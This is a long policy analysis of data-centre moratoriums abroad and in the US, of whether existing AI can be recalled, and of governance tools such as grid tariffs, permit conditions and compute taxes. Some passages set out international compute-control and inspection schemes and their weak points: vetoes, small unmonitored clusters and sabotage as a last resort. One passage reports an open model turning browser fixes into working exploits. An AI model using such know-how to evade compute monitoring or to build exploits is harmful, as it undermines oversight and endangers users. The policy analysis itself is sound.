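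Companies without agreements did much worse. The developer Dataplex went into voluntary liquidation after EirGrid refused to supply two of its sites, and Interxion paused its Dublin expansion plans, according to DCD's *11 data centers in Dublin set to rely on Ireland's gas network*. An industry group claimed in The Irish Times' *Data centre restrictions driving investment to other countries says industry group* (2024) that the curbs were pushing big projects to other European countries. Dublin still had 1,150 MW in operation in the first half of 2025, second in Europe to London. The freeze seems to have sent some new projects abroad while leaving Dublin's existing cluster free to expand.

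Some developers turned to gas instead. By February 2023, 11 data centres had contracts with the gas network, eight of which might run without the electricity grid, and the gas operator had also stopped offering new contracts. In June 2025 the number was still 11, with 15 more data centres waiting, according to The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025). Texas faced the same loophole when it froze grid connections in 2026.

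The replacement policy took four years. The rules that the CRU published in December 2025 require a new data centre to provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its maximum demand. It must also, within six years, cover at least 80% of its annual consumption with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland. These terms are tougher than any American grid now imposes, and they resemble the PJM market monitor's proposal that data centres should bring their own supply.

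But the rules have opened very little room for new sites. In May 2026 EirGrid still described greater Dublin as "fully constrained". One reason is that the new policy requires generators, and each one adds to the surge of current that flows when a fault occurs. In Dublin that surge can already exceed what the circuit breakers can safely interrupt. EirGrid thinks it could fit in 150 to 300 MW around Galway, Limerick and Cork, but probably not before the mid-2030s. Developers have expressed interest in another 6 GW.

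Jeffrey Depp, who opposes moratoriums on free-market grounds, argues in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) that they do not add generators or speed up power lines. He was writing about the United States, but Ireland is good evidence for his argument. Four years of restrictions there led to a stricter policy, and the grid was still too weak to connect many more data centres. His claim that a blocked data centre "simply goes elsewhere" fits Johor better than Dataplex.

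### Local refusals in the United States

American moratoriums are mostly too recent for anyone to measure their effects, but a few cases show how they can turn out.

In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, voted for a one-year moratorium, one of the first in the country. Residents had objected to a secretive project on about 440 acres near the wells that supply the city's drinking water. The developer withdrew its application before the council voted, so public opposition stopped that project and the moratorium only prevented others from replacing it.

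The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* cites Memphis as evidence that developers respond to local opposition by moving to a neighbouring jurisdiction. Its source is a news report on xAI's plan for a $20 billion data centre in Mississippi. But Memphis had no moratorium, and xAI kept its existing data centres there. The company may have crossed the state line to avoid opposition, or it may have wanted another site close to the ones it had.

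In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a data centre of about 1.4 GW, intended for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a lawful use of land. The township had little money for a long court case and settled within weeks. The settlement allowed construction but required the developer to limit noise and water use and to pay about $14 million towards fire services, farmland preservation and community projects. A moratorium adopted before the developer applied might have been easier to defend, because it would have postponed a decision instead of refusing particular landowners.

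Some pauses have led to permanent rules. Groton, Connecticut, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centres above 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500 square feet, which excludes any large AI site. In Ohio, the utility AEP stopped accepting new data-centre connections until July 2025 and designed a cost-sharing tariff for data centres. Depp praises the tariff as an alternative to a moratorium, but AEP had halted new connections first.

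There is no complete national count of projects that opposition has stopped. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Delayed projects made up most of this value. The news outlet Heatmap counted at least 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, roughly four times as many as in 2024. Together the cancelled projects would have used about 4.7 GW, only a little over 1% of the capacity that American developers were planning by late 2026, although many of the planned projects will never be built.

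Both counts measure opposition in general, not just moratoriums, and dollar totals depend on what developers announced. A project that one town loses may also reappear in another, so the country has not lost it. JLL estimates that 57% of projects worldwide were at least three months late in 2025, but it lists slow grid connections and equipment shortages as causes along with residents' objections.

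### How a halt benefits existing owners

Even a modest rise in rents during a halt would be worth a lot to the owners of existing data centres. A company that rents out 50 MW at $150 per kilowatt a month brings in $90 million a year. If a moratorium lets it raise rents by 10%, it earns another $9 million a year without spending anything. A site with permits but no building also becomes more valuable, because nobody else can get permits.

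The foreign pauses offer some evidence of this advantage, though little on rents themselves. In Ireland, the companies that could grow were those with unused connection agreements. The Business Times' *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW* reports that all four winners of Singapore's 2026 tender already operated there, with 22 data centres between them according to their websites. Experienced companies may simply have made the best proposals. Only 4.9% of Singapore's capacity is vacant, compared with more than 20% in Jakarta and Bangkok, which suggests that landlords in Singapore have strong bargaining power. But Johor's vacancy rate is just 0.7%, so a market can be very tight even where companies are building fast.

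Not every existing company gains from a pause. Interxion already had data centres in Dublin but could not expand them, and the number of Dutch companies renting out data-centre space fell from 111 in 2019 to 95 in 2023. The advantage goes to owners with spare capacity or unused permits. Under the federal bill, unused permits would be worthless during the freeze, so the advantage would go to owners of working data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would benefit mainly by charging more for cloud computing, which would raise costs for smaller AI companies that rent from them.

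Governments can recover some of this gain, as Singapore does by making companies offer investment and cleaner power in return for scarce capacity. The federal bill has no equivalent during the halt, though it makes wealth-sharing a condition for ending it.

### From a city to a whole country

The foreign pauses applied only to new sites, as New York's order does, so they are a fairly good guide to what that order might do. The federal bill would also stop construction under way and forbid upgrades, which none of the three foreign governments tried. It would slow growth much sooner, so the foreign pauses are a poor guide to its effects.

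The bill would also displace construction differently. Developers refused in Singapore could build within an hour's drive. To build despite a refusal by Congress, they would have to leave the United States, and the bill's export ban would make it hard to take American chips with them. But AI training is easier to move than much of the work that data centres did in 2019. RTÉ noted that operators wanted to stay in Dublin because milliseconds matter when their sites exchange data, but a company training a model can put its chips thousands of kilometres from its customers.

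It is also hard to know what would have happened without the pauses. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a year into Dublin's pause and after Amsterdam and Singapore had lifted theirs, and demand for data centres rose everywhere. Nobody has identified a comparable city that faced the same boom and grid shortages without a pause.

The rules that followed the foreign pauses covered land, electricity and water. Regulators and city councils could write them under their existing authority, but still took one to four years. None of those pauses depended on new laws about job losses or the safety of AI models, as the pause in the federal bill would, so they give little idea of how long Congress would take.

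These pauses also didn't test whether a building freeze slows AI. Singapore and Dublin each have less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, and AI companies could put their chips elsewhere. A halt across the United States would be the first large enough to leave many of those chips without a data centre.

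## Whether existing AI can be recalled

The pauses in Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin left working data centres alone, so they offer no evidence on whether a government could take existing AI out of use. Opponents of a moratorium often say that AI has already spread too far to be recalled, which is true of published models and know-how but mostly false of buildings, chips and the models that companies keep on their own servers.

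### Buildings and chips

A government can close a data centre much as it can any other large building. The owner cannot hide the site, and the operator can cut the power in minutes. The difficulties are legal and economic, such as compensation, lawsuits and the loss of the site's services.

Chips are harder to control because owners can move them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the computing power of as few as 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

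Electricity use helps explain the difference. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts, which requires a substation and large cooling equipment. Sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Smuggling adds to the problem. Scher and his co-authors think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China illegally.

However, most AI chips are in a fairly small number of large sites, so governments could quickly locate most of the world's compute even if they never found all of it. Chips also work for only a few years, far less time than guns, so a hidden stock would lose most of its value unless someone kept replacing it.

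### Models on company servers

A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, and a government can make it do so. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because officials feared that people would use it for hacking and terrorism. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recounts in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the government allowed Anthropic to release it again only after the company promised more safeguards. Anthropic has also chosen not to release another model, Mythos, to the general public.

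The Fable ban is a clear counterexample to the claim that nobody can recall AI. It worked because customers had never held a copy of the model. A withdrawal would fail if somebody had already stolen the weights, and it would not affect other models trained on the withdrawn model's answers. Leahy and Alfour report that unauthorised people have already gained access to Mythos, and repeat a rumour that it leaked to China. Unauthorised use is much less serious than copying the weights, though, because the company can still cut off a user.

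### Published weights

Nobody can recover a model's weights once a developer has published them. Thousands of people may hold copies, and a copy on a disconnected hard drive is undetectable. Even the MIRI researchers, who have proposed some of the strictest controls on AI, accept that governments could not stop people from using such models.

They do think governments could prevent large modifications. Their proposal would limit further training of any existing model to 10^23 operations. But it would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, and by their estimates of chip speed, 16 H100s could perform that many operations in about 73 days. The limit would therefore stop companies and law-abiding researchers more reliably than it would stop a determined small group, although the largest models might not fit in the memory of 16 H100s during training.

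New open-weight models are easier to control than those already released. According to Alexander, most new ones come from China, so an American ban on hosting them would achieve little, but a Chinese ban on producing them would be effective. Cost might also end open-weight releases. The latest models cost more than $100 million to train, and he doubts that companies would spend $10 billion on a model in 2030 and then give it away.

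### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough measure of how much AI can no longer be recalled. Researchers usually calculate it by taking an open-weight model's test score and counting the months since a closed model first scored as high.

The lag in general ability is short. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It had put the lag at three months in October 2025, but the difference is small enough that the gap may not have widened. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different general index and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months in June.

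The lag does not measure how much better the best closed model is. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the spring, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. Open models may also be less capable than their public test scores suggest if their developers have tuned them to do well on those tests.

Open models are further behind in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on its cyber index. The lag was about seven months on a test of whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. The cyber lag implies that anyone with enough hardware now has permanent access to the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had in the first months of 2026.

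That level of ability is already dangerous. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker who understands the fix can work out the flaw. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had done this with Firefox fixes. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim.

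In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. A company that lost access to Claude could therefore move some of its work to a model that no government can withdraw.

Alexander expects open models to match Fable and Mythos in 6 to 12 months if the trend holds. A government that wants to keep such abilities from becoming widely available therefore has perhaps a year in which a recall would still work. But the lag could change, because some Chinese developers depend on copying American models.

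### The hardware needed to run a published model

Anyone can download a large model, but running it takes a lot of fast memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights times the size of each. Developers often store a weight in one byte, or in half a byte with some loss of accuracy.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an open model from July 2025, has 235 billion weights, so at one byte each it needs 235 gigabytes. Three H100s would barely hold it, and four would be more practical. Alexander puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so the four chips alone would cost about $160,000, though a user could rent them by the hour. Google's Gemma 4 has a version with 31 billion weights. At half a byte each, they take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on an expensive gaming card.

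Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the best AI within a year. Abilities therefore spread in two stages, first to people who can afford several data-centre chips and then to people with a good home computer.

Hardware still limits how much anyone can do with a published model. One person with a gaming graphics card can run a few copies slowly. Running thousands of copies at once, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, takes a data centre or a large rented cluster. A government that monitored big clusters could therefore restrict large-scale use of a model it could not recall.

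### Know-how

Know-how is at least as hard to recall as published weights. Scher and his co-authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that tens of millions of people may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Much of the research is public. A government could still slow the growth of know-how, because probably only hundreds of people know how to build a leading model. The head of Amazon's research laboratory for general AI said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute to build one.

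Limits on chips alone would gradually stop working as algorithms improved, because the remaining hardware could do more. Suppose governments allowed people to keep 16 H100s, which would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same result would need a twenty-seventh of the operations, and the 16 chips could finish in 27 days.

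### From shutting clusters down to confining them

In March 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine that the six-month pause in training requested by an open letter a week earlier was not enough. He called on governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips. This demand went well beyond the moratoriums of 2026 because it covered data centres already running.

His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI's draft agreement draws on this argument, but Scher and his co-authors say even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement. It has no end date, and they expect the halt might need to last decades.

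The draft is milder than the 2023 article in one important way. It would confine existing chips instead of switching them all off, so companies could keep serving customers with the models they already have. It would prohibit new training according to the number of operations used:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of a recent leading training run.
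- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers would have to submit their code and data, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22 operations, developers would need no approval.

The upper limit is low even by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention that January, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by the middle of the year. The MIRI researchers set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will make future models of the same size more capable.

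Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters would still own their chips but would have to move them to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The draft's figures for different cluster sizes show why the large ones come first:

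| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for locating clusters this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

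These dates do not quite fit the agreement's text, which gives countries 120 days to gather all covered chips. The schedule allows up to two years to find the smallest clusters, which seems more realistic. Governments could meet the first day's target only if they already knew where the large sites were.

### How countries would check on one another

Once the chips were in known places, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was using them for prohibited training. One method is to allow only slow connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, but with current methods they need to exchange much less to answer users' questions. A data centre with slow connections could therefore keep running a chatbot but could not easily train a new one.

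Inspectors would also watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the work operators had declared. Later, they might use controls built into the chips, which Scher and his co-authors think are probably two to five years from being secure enough. If inspectors could not verify how a site was using its chips, its operator would have to switch them off.

Countries could also ask for a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access to a suspicious site within 24 hours. These inspections need the consent of every member of an executive council, which would start with just the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft compensates by having both countries gather their own intelligence, and a veto would itself look suspicious, but the check would still be weakest on the two countries that matter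 most.

Another weakness, which has grown since 2025, is the draft's focus on training. Its sponsors chose that focus because they thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Anthropic has since used its own models to speed up its research. If running an existing model can produce better training methods, inspectors would have to know what the model was working on as well as whether anyone was training a new one. The MIRI researchers admit they don't know how difficult this would be.

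### Whether the rules would reach home computers

Alexander's post defends a different proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China would jointly control AI chips and slowly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Either country would eventually be able to halt the chips remotely. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search for old ones.

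Several of his readers objected that the law cannot separate AI chips from ordinary ones. Training a model and drawing video game graphics both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. If the law set a limit, manufacturers would design chips just below it, AI developers would buy them, and regulators would have to lower the limit until it covered home computers. One reader, who builds powerful home machines from old server parts, feared losing that freedom as today's data-centre chips become cheap.

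The two kinds of chip do similar arithmetic, but for now AI chips are far more useful for training, because small chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. According to Alexander, the largest successful training run across scattered locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. MIRI's draft also depends less on the definition of an AI chip than the objection implies, because it counts a cluster's total power and covers other chips that people could adapt for AI.

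The objection becomes stronger over time. Plan A concedes that if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might have to cap it or make manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander expects the doubling in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI makes the economy grow much faster. He is right that nobody would confiscate today's laptops, but his critics can reasonably object that people would later lose some control over computers they own. Manufacturers might also struggle to block AI training without slowing graphics or scientific work.

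### Surveillance and force

Critics have called Plan A's controls "Orwellian". Alexander replies that the United States already treats addictive medicines such as Xanax in a similar way. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections, and a database records each sale. Doctors and patients find the system very annoying, but it has not created a police state. He also points out that few people noticed when, in January 2026, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and to make sure those customers did the same with their own customers.

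The comparison with Xanax works well for factories, since very few companies can make advanced chips, but less well for chips already sold. Alexander contrasts Xanax with cocaine, where trying to enforce a ban led to police raids and powerful smuggling gangs. The large illegal trade in H100s suggests that chip controls could have some of the same problems, at least in countries that refused to take part.

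His defence also does not cover all of MIRI's draft, which restricts research as well as chips. Governments would ban work that made general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The essay *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* is roughly right about which limits are acceptable. It argues that limits on hardware are by far the most feasible without overriding individual rights, and that limits on software and publication require close surveillance of engineers.

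MIRI's researchers accept that governments could abuse these powers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give one to ten people more power than anyone has ever had. This is a serious answer if superintelligence is likely within a few years. If it is decades away or impossible, the research limits would impose a large and certain loss of freedom for little benefit.

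If a country tried to build superintelligence and sanctions failed, the draft would also let others sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres as a last resort. Signatories would agree not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. That promise might hold if the target were a small state, but the United States and China seem unlikely to accept an attack on their own territory. Between nuclear powers, a mistake about what a data centre was doing could start a war. A country that left the agreement would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, which might make some governments reluctant to join.

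The effect on users would depend on which proposal governments adopted. If they shut down all large clusters, as Yudkowsky wanted in 2023, ChatGPT users would lose the service or have to rely on small models. Under MIRI's draft, users would keep current services, with some interruptions where inspectors could not verify a site, but would not get more capable general models. Under Plan A, they would get better models more slowly. Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent.

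### Undoing past AI and preventing future AI

People who say that the genie is out of the bottle often move from one conclusion to a much larger one. The first is that nobody can undo the AI that already exists. The second is that nobody can prevent more capable AI. To get from one to the other, they need an additional premise:

1. Governments cannot recall published models or know-how.
2. Published models and know-how, together with whatever hardware governments cannot control, are enough to build much more capable AI.
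3. Therefore governments cannot prevent much more capable AI.

The first premise is true, but the second is false at present. A leading training run uses about 10^26 operations, which would take an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s about 200 years, so developers still depend on large groups of chips, which governments can find.

That claim could become true as algorithms improve. If they kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after five years the same 16 chips could train a model as good as today's best in about ten months. If software improved sixfold each year, it would take only three years to reach that point. Both estimates assume that the trend would hold for a very small cluster, which is doubtful, and a model much more capable than today's best would need more compute or more time. Even so, a government relying on chip controls alone to prevent dangerous AI would probably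 have years to act rather than decades.

Other people reach the second conclusion for political reasons. They believe that the United States and China will never agree to strict limits, or that neither would keep its word. They may be right, and the MIRI researchers themselves wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. But this prediction about governments would be just as plausible if no company had ever published a model. And although nothing can bring back a published file, a serious accident might persuade both governments to negotiate.

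Leahy and Alfour show that someone can accept the first conclusion and reject the second. They fear that existing data centres could run superintelligence, but they also hope for an international agreement. These views are consistent only if the agreement also controls how companies use the chips they already have.

An agreement on future AI would not make people safe from existing models, though supporters of strict controls sometimes write as if it would. Even if every country signed MIRI's draft, anyone with a few suitable chips could still use GLM-5.3 to turn a published Firefox fix into an attack. The practical defence is for browser makers to get fixes to users before attackers can exploit them.

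## Governing and repurposing what is already built

Faster security fixes are part of a broader approach that accepts that AI exists and tries to control what people do with it. Its supporters may consider AI harmful, but they argue that most of the harm comes from how companies use it and who owns it, so halting construction would not address most of it. Rules can also cover data centres and models already in operation, which a moratorium does not. Supporters also expect legislatures to pass such rules sooner than a ban.

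The prediction about speed has held up in Congress so far. The moratorium bill did not advance in 2026, but on 3 December President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). It requires data centres to pay for new generation and transmission, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. The claim about reaching data centres already in operation is weaker, because most of the rules in force in late 2026 apply mainly to new sites.

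### Charging data centres for the grid

Cost-sharing tariffs are spreading quickly. Depp cites E3's count of at least 38 special tariffs for very large customers since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. Many charge customers for the power they reserve, even if they don't use it. Suppose a developer reserves 200 MW and the utility builds lines for that amount, but the developer finishes only a quarter of the site. If the developer paid only for the power it used, other customers would have to cover most of the cost of the lines. With a minimum bill of 80%, it would pay as though it were using 160 MW.

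State regulators have traditionally handled these arrangements. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission between states, told regional grid operators to fix their connection rules for data centres or justify them, according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*. But it declined to take over large connections from the states, as Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge* reports.

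BAAJA gives FERC a larger role. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, explains that federal regulators must make large data centres pay for both their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, and that states could use the revenue to cut other customers' rates. The Senate's version applies above 20 MW, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. The moratorium bill uses the same threshold. The House's Ratepayer Protection Act, whose cost rule was optional for states, set its threshold at 100 MW, as BTW Media reported when the bill left committee.

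The consultancy Grid Strategies estimates that data centres will contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than they would have paid otherwise. A charge of $5.5 billion a year is unlikely to slow the big technology companies much, since Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone plan to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026. Household savings will probably be small too. The Rhodium Group, a research firm whose analysis is cited by the sponsors of the Senate energy bill, expects them to be $50 to $78 a year by 2040. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, promised "hundreds of dollars each year", according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026).

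It isn't clear whether the charge will apply to existing data centres. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who helped write the law, says in WOKV's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* that it covers "current and future" ones. The Associated Press account in Neenan (2026), *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, mentions only new ones. FERC's detailed requirements may settle the question.

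The law also makes building easier by shortening the time for challenging a project on environmental grounds, limiting who can sue and reducing the power of courts to block construction. Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, says in Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026) that the administration now has two years to push through permits for data centres on federal public land. Oregon's two senators wanted to ban such projects, but Republicans blocked their attempt to get votes on amendments, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*. BAAJA therefore helps people who object to data centres because of electricity bills a little, but probably hurts those who want a say in whether a project goes ahead.

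### Disclosure and permit conditions in Pennsylvania

Regulators cannot charge a data centre correctly, or tell a town what to expect, without knowing how much power and water it uses. Companies don't reliably volunteer this information. When Texas surveyed 377 companies about their planned projects, only 28 replied, according to Depp.

A Pennsylvania budget law passed in July requires annual reports on energy use, according to *Pennsylvania data centers face increased oversight under new law* (DiGangi, 2026). An executive order that Governor Josh Shapiro signed on 18 August adds water use, with reports due from July 2027. The order also restricts secrecy agreements, though less than the governor's announcement suggests. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Pennsylvania Tightens Permitting Rules for Large Data Centers*, describes the ban as applying to state agencies, so a township could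 perhaps still sign such an agreement. At the federal level, BAAJA will require utilities to report their sales to data centres separately.

Shapiro's order goes further by attaching conditions to permits. The conditions are the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards, which he published in full in May as terms for receiving state support. The state House voted in June to write them into law, but the Senate did not act, according to Power Magazine. Shapiro then imposed them through the permits his own environmental department issues.

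*Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) sets out the state's procedure for data-centre permits. If a developer signs a binding agreement to pay the full cost of its power supply, consult residents early, hire locally and conserve water, the permitting department reviews its applications as they arrive, but issues no permit until the local authorities have approved the project. If the developer refuses to sign, the department won't begin its review until every local approval is in place, and the developer loses the state's sales-tax exemption on equipment.

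Refusal is therefore slow and expensive, but legal. Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (2026) describes the order as a bet that developers will not refuse. WPSU's *What Democratic control in Harrisburg could mean for Pennsylvania data centers* (2026) quotes an environmental advocate as saying in mid-November that nobody had signed an agreement. Amazon and the data-centre company QTS have since signed agreements for four projects, according to Times Leader's *DEP secures legal agreements with data center developers*. Two of the sites will get their power from new sources instead of the existing grid. For the other two, where Amazon had already arranged its supply, the company will spend $300 million over five years to lower other customers' electricity costs.

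Some of the terms are modest. By 2036, 32% of the sites' power must be clean, so about two thirds could come from gas. The fine for a violation is $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year. A company renting out 50 MW of data-centre capacity at $150 per kilowatt a month takes in ten times as much. Amazon's projects are likely to be larger than that, so the threat of withholding later permits probably matters more than the fine.

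Depp objects that GRID dictates which kinds of energy developers use, how they employ people and what they give to communities, even though no governor can know the best power mix for 2035. He would charge developers for the costs they cause and let them work out the rest. His objection is reasonable for the choice of power plants but less convincing for early consultation, which no price on electricity would produce.

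The order covers new permit applications, so it does little about sites that already have their permits. In August the department knew of 58 projects under discussion, of which only five had every permit for their first phase.

### Reviewing models, auditing companies and taxing compute

Rules on electricity and permits don't stop a model from helping someone break into a hospital's computers. The main proposals to address such harm are reviews before release and outside audits. In a review, the developer gives testers an unreleased model, the testers try to get it to do dangerous things, and a regulator decides whether the company may release it. In an audit, the auditor examines the company, checking, for example, whether staff ran the safety tests they reported and whether the model weights are secure.

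Congress has not made review or testing compulsory, though Amodei's proposed law and the bill Representative Trahan is preparing would each deal with at least one of them. The temporary ban on Claude Fable applied to one model and did not create a general system of review. A review just before release can also come too late, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

Taxes on AI are only proposals too. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax on data centres' energy use. Others prefer a tax on tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders write in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier on Security) that the two taxes would have much the same effect.

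That is roughly true of the revenue, but the taxes would discourage different things. A tax on tokens sold to customers would fall on inference, so a company could train a very powerful model without paying it. An energy tax would cover training as well, but without exemptions it would also fall on data centres that run no AI. A tax on the number of operations would be the most precise, but auditors would have to count them.

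The tax rate matters more than the tax's design. A worldwide tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres of all kinds used in 2025 would raise $4.9 billion. That is less than 1% of what the four largest American builders plan to spend this year, so companies would barely notice it. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that technology companies would avoid such a tax as they avoid others. Electricity use is much harder to shift abroad than profits, although a high tax in one country would encourage companies to build their next data centre elsewhere.

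| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach what already runs? |
|---|---|---|
| BAAJA cost rule | Federal law, but regulators must fill in the details | Unclear |
| Large-customer tariffs | In force at many utilities | Mostly aimed at new demand |
| Energy and water reports | Required in Pennsylvania | Yes |
| GRID conditions | Executive order in force in Pennsylvania | Only when a site needs a new permit |
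| Review of models before release | Proposed in Congress | Would apply mainly to new models |
| Outside audits of AI companies | Proposed | Yes |
| Tax on energy, tokens or operations | Proposed | Yes |

Apart from disclosure rules, the measures that would clearly apply to existing AI have not passed. The measures that have passed mostly set terms for construction, which a moratorium would also control. Supporters of governing existing AI can therefore show that rules can pass sooner than a ban and that rules can apply to existing systems, but they have few examples of rules that do both.

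### Public computing, public models and public shares

Repurposing would change who benefits from AI as well as what companies may do with it. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions build and run their own models. Private companies could still operate, but they would have to offer something at least as good to win customers. They distinguish this proposal from "sovereign AI", a label technology companies often use when selling systems to governments without giving the public any control.

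Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built on an existing public supercomputer, using appropriately licensed data and renewable power. They admit that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Its larger version has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth as many as a recent leading training run.

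The gap in hardware is wider. The Swiss machine, Alps, has about 10,000 AI chips. That many chips would draw about 14 MW in standard Nvidia racks, while Amazon's New Carlisle site has a capacity of 1,037 MW. The gap in spending is similar. At $40,000 each, $1 billion buys 25,000 H100 chips, not counting a building or electricity. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $1 billion about every ten and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026.

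A public option at this scale can give researchers a model they can inspect, but it puts little commercial pressure on OpenAI. The best open-weight models trail by only a few months, so public agencies could narrow the gap cheaply by running someone else's, but they would have no control over its training.

Reserving part of a private data centre would provide much more computing than most public budgets can. Five per cent of New Carlisle is about 52 MW, enough for some 37,000 chips in Nvidia racks and more than three times the size of Alps. A state could ask for such a share for scientific or safety research in return for a permit. Pennsylvania asks for clean power in a similar way, though none of GRID's requirements concerns compute. The owner would lose the income from that share, so the condition would work like a tax collected in computing time. Auditors would also have to check that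 researchers got the chips.

Senator Sanders has proposed the largest change of ownership, a national wealth fund that would take 50% of the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The government would get half the seats on each board, which it could use to block harmful decisions, and the public would share the profits. If a court treated the transfer as a seizure of property, the Constitution would require the government to pay for the stock, which would be worth $500 billion in a company valued at $1 trillion.

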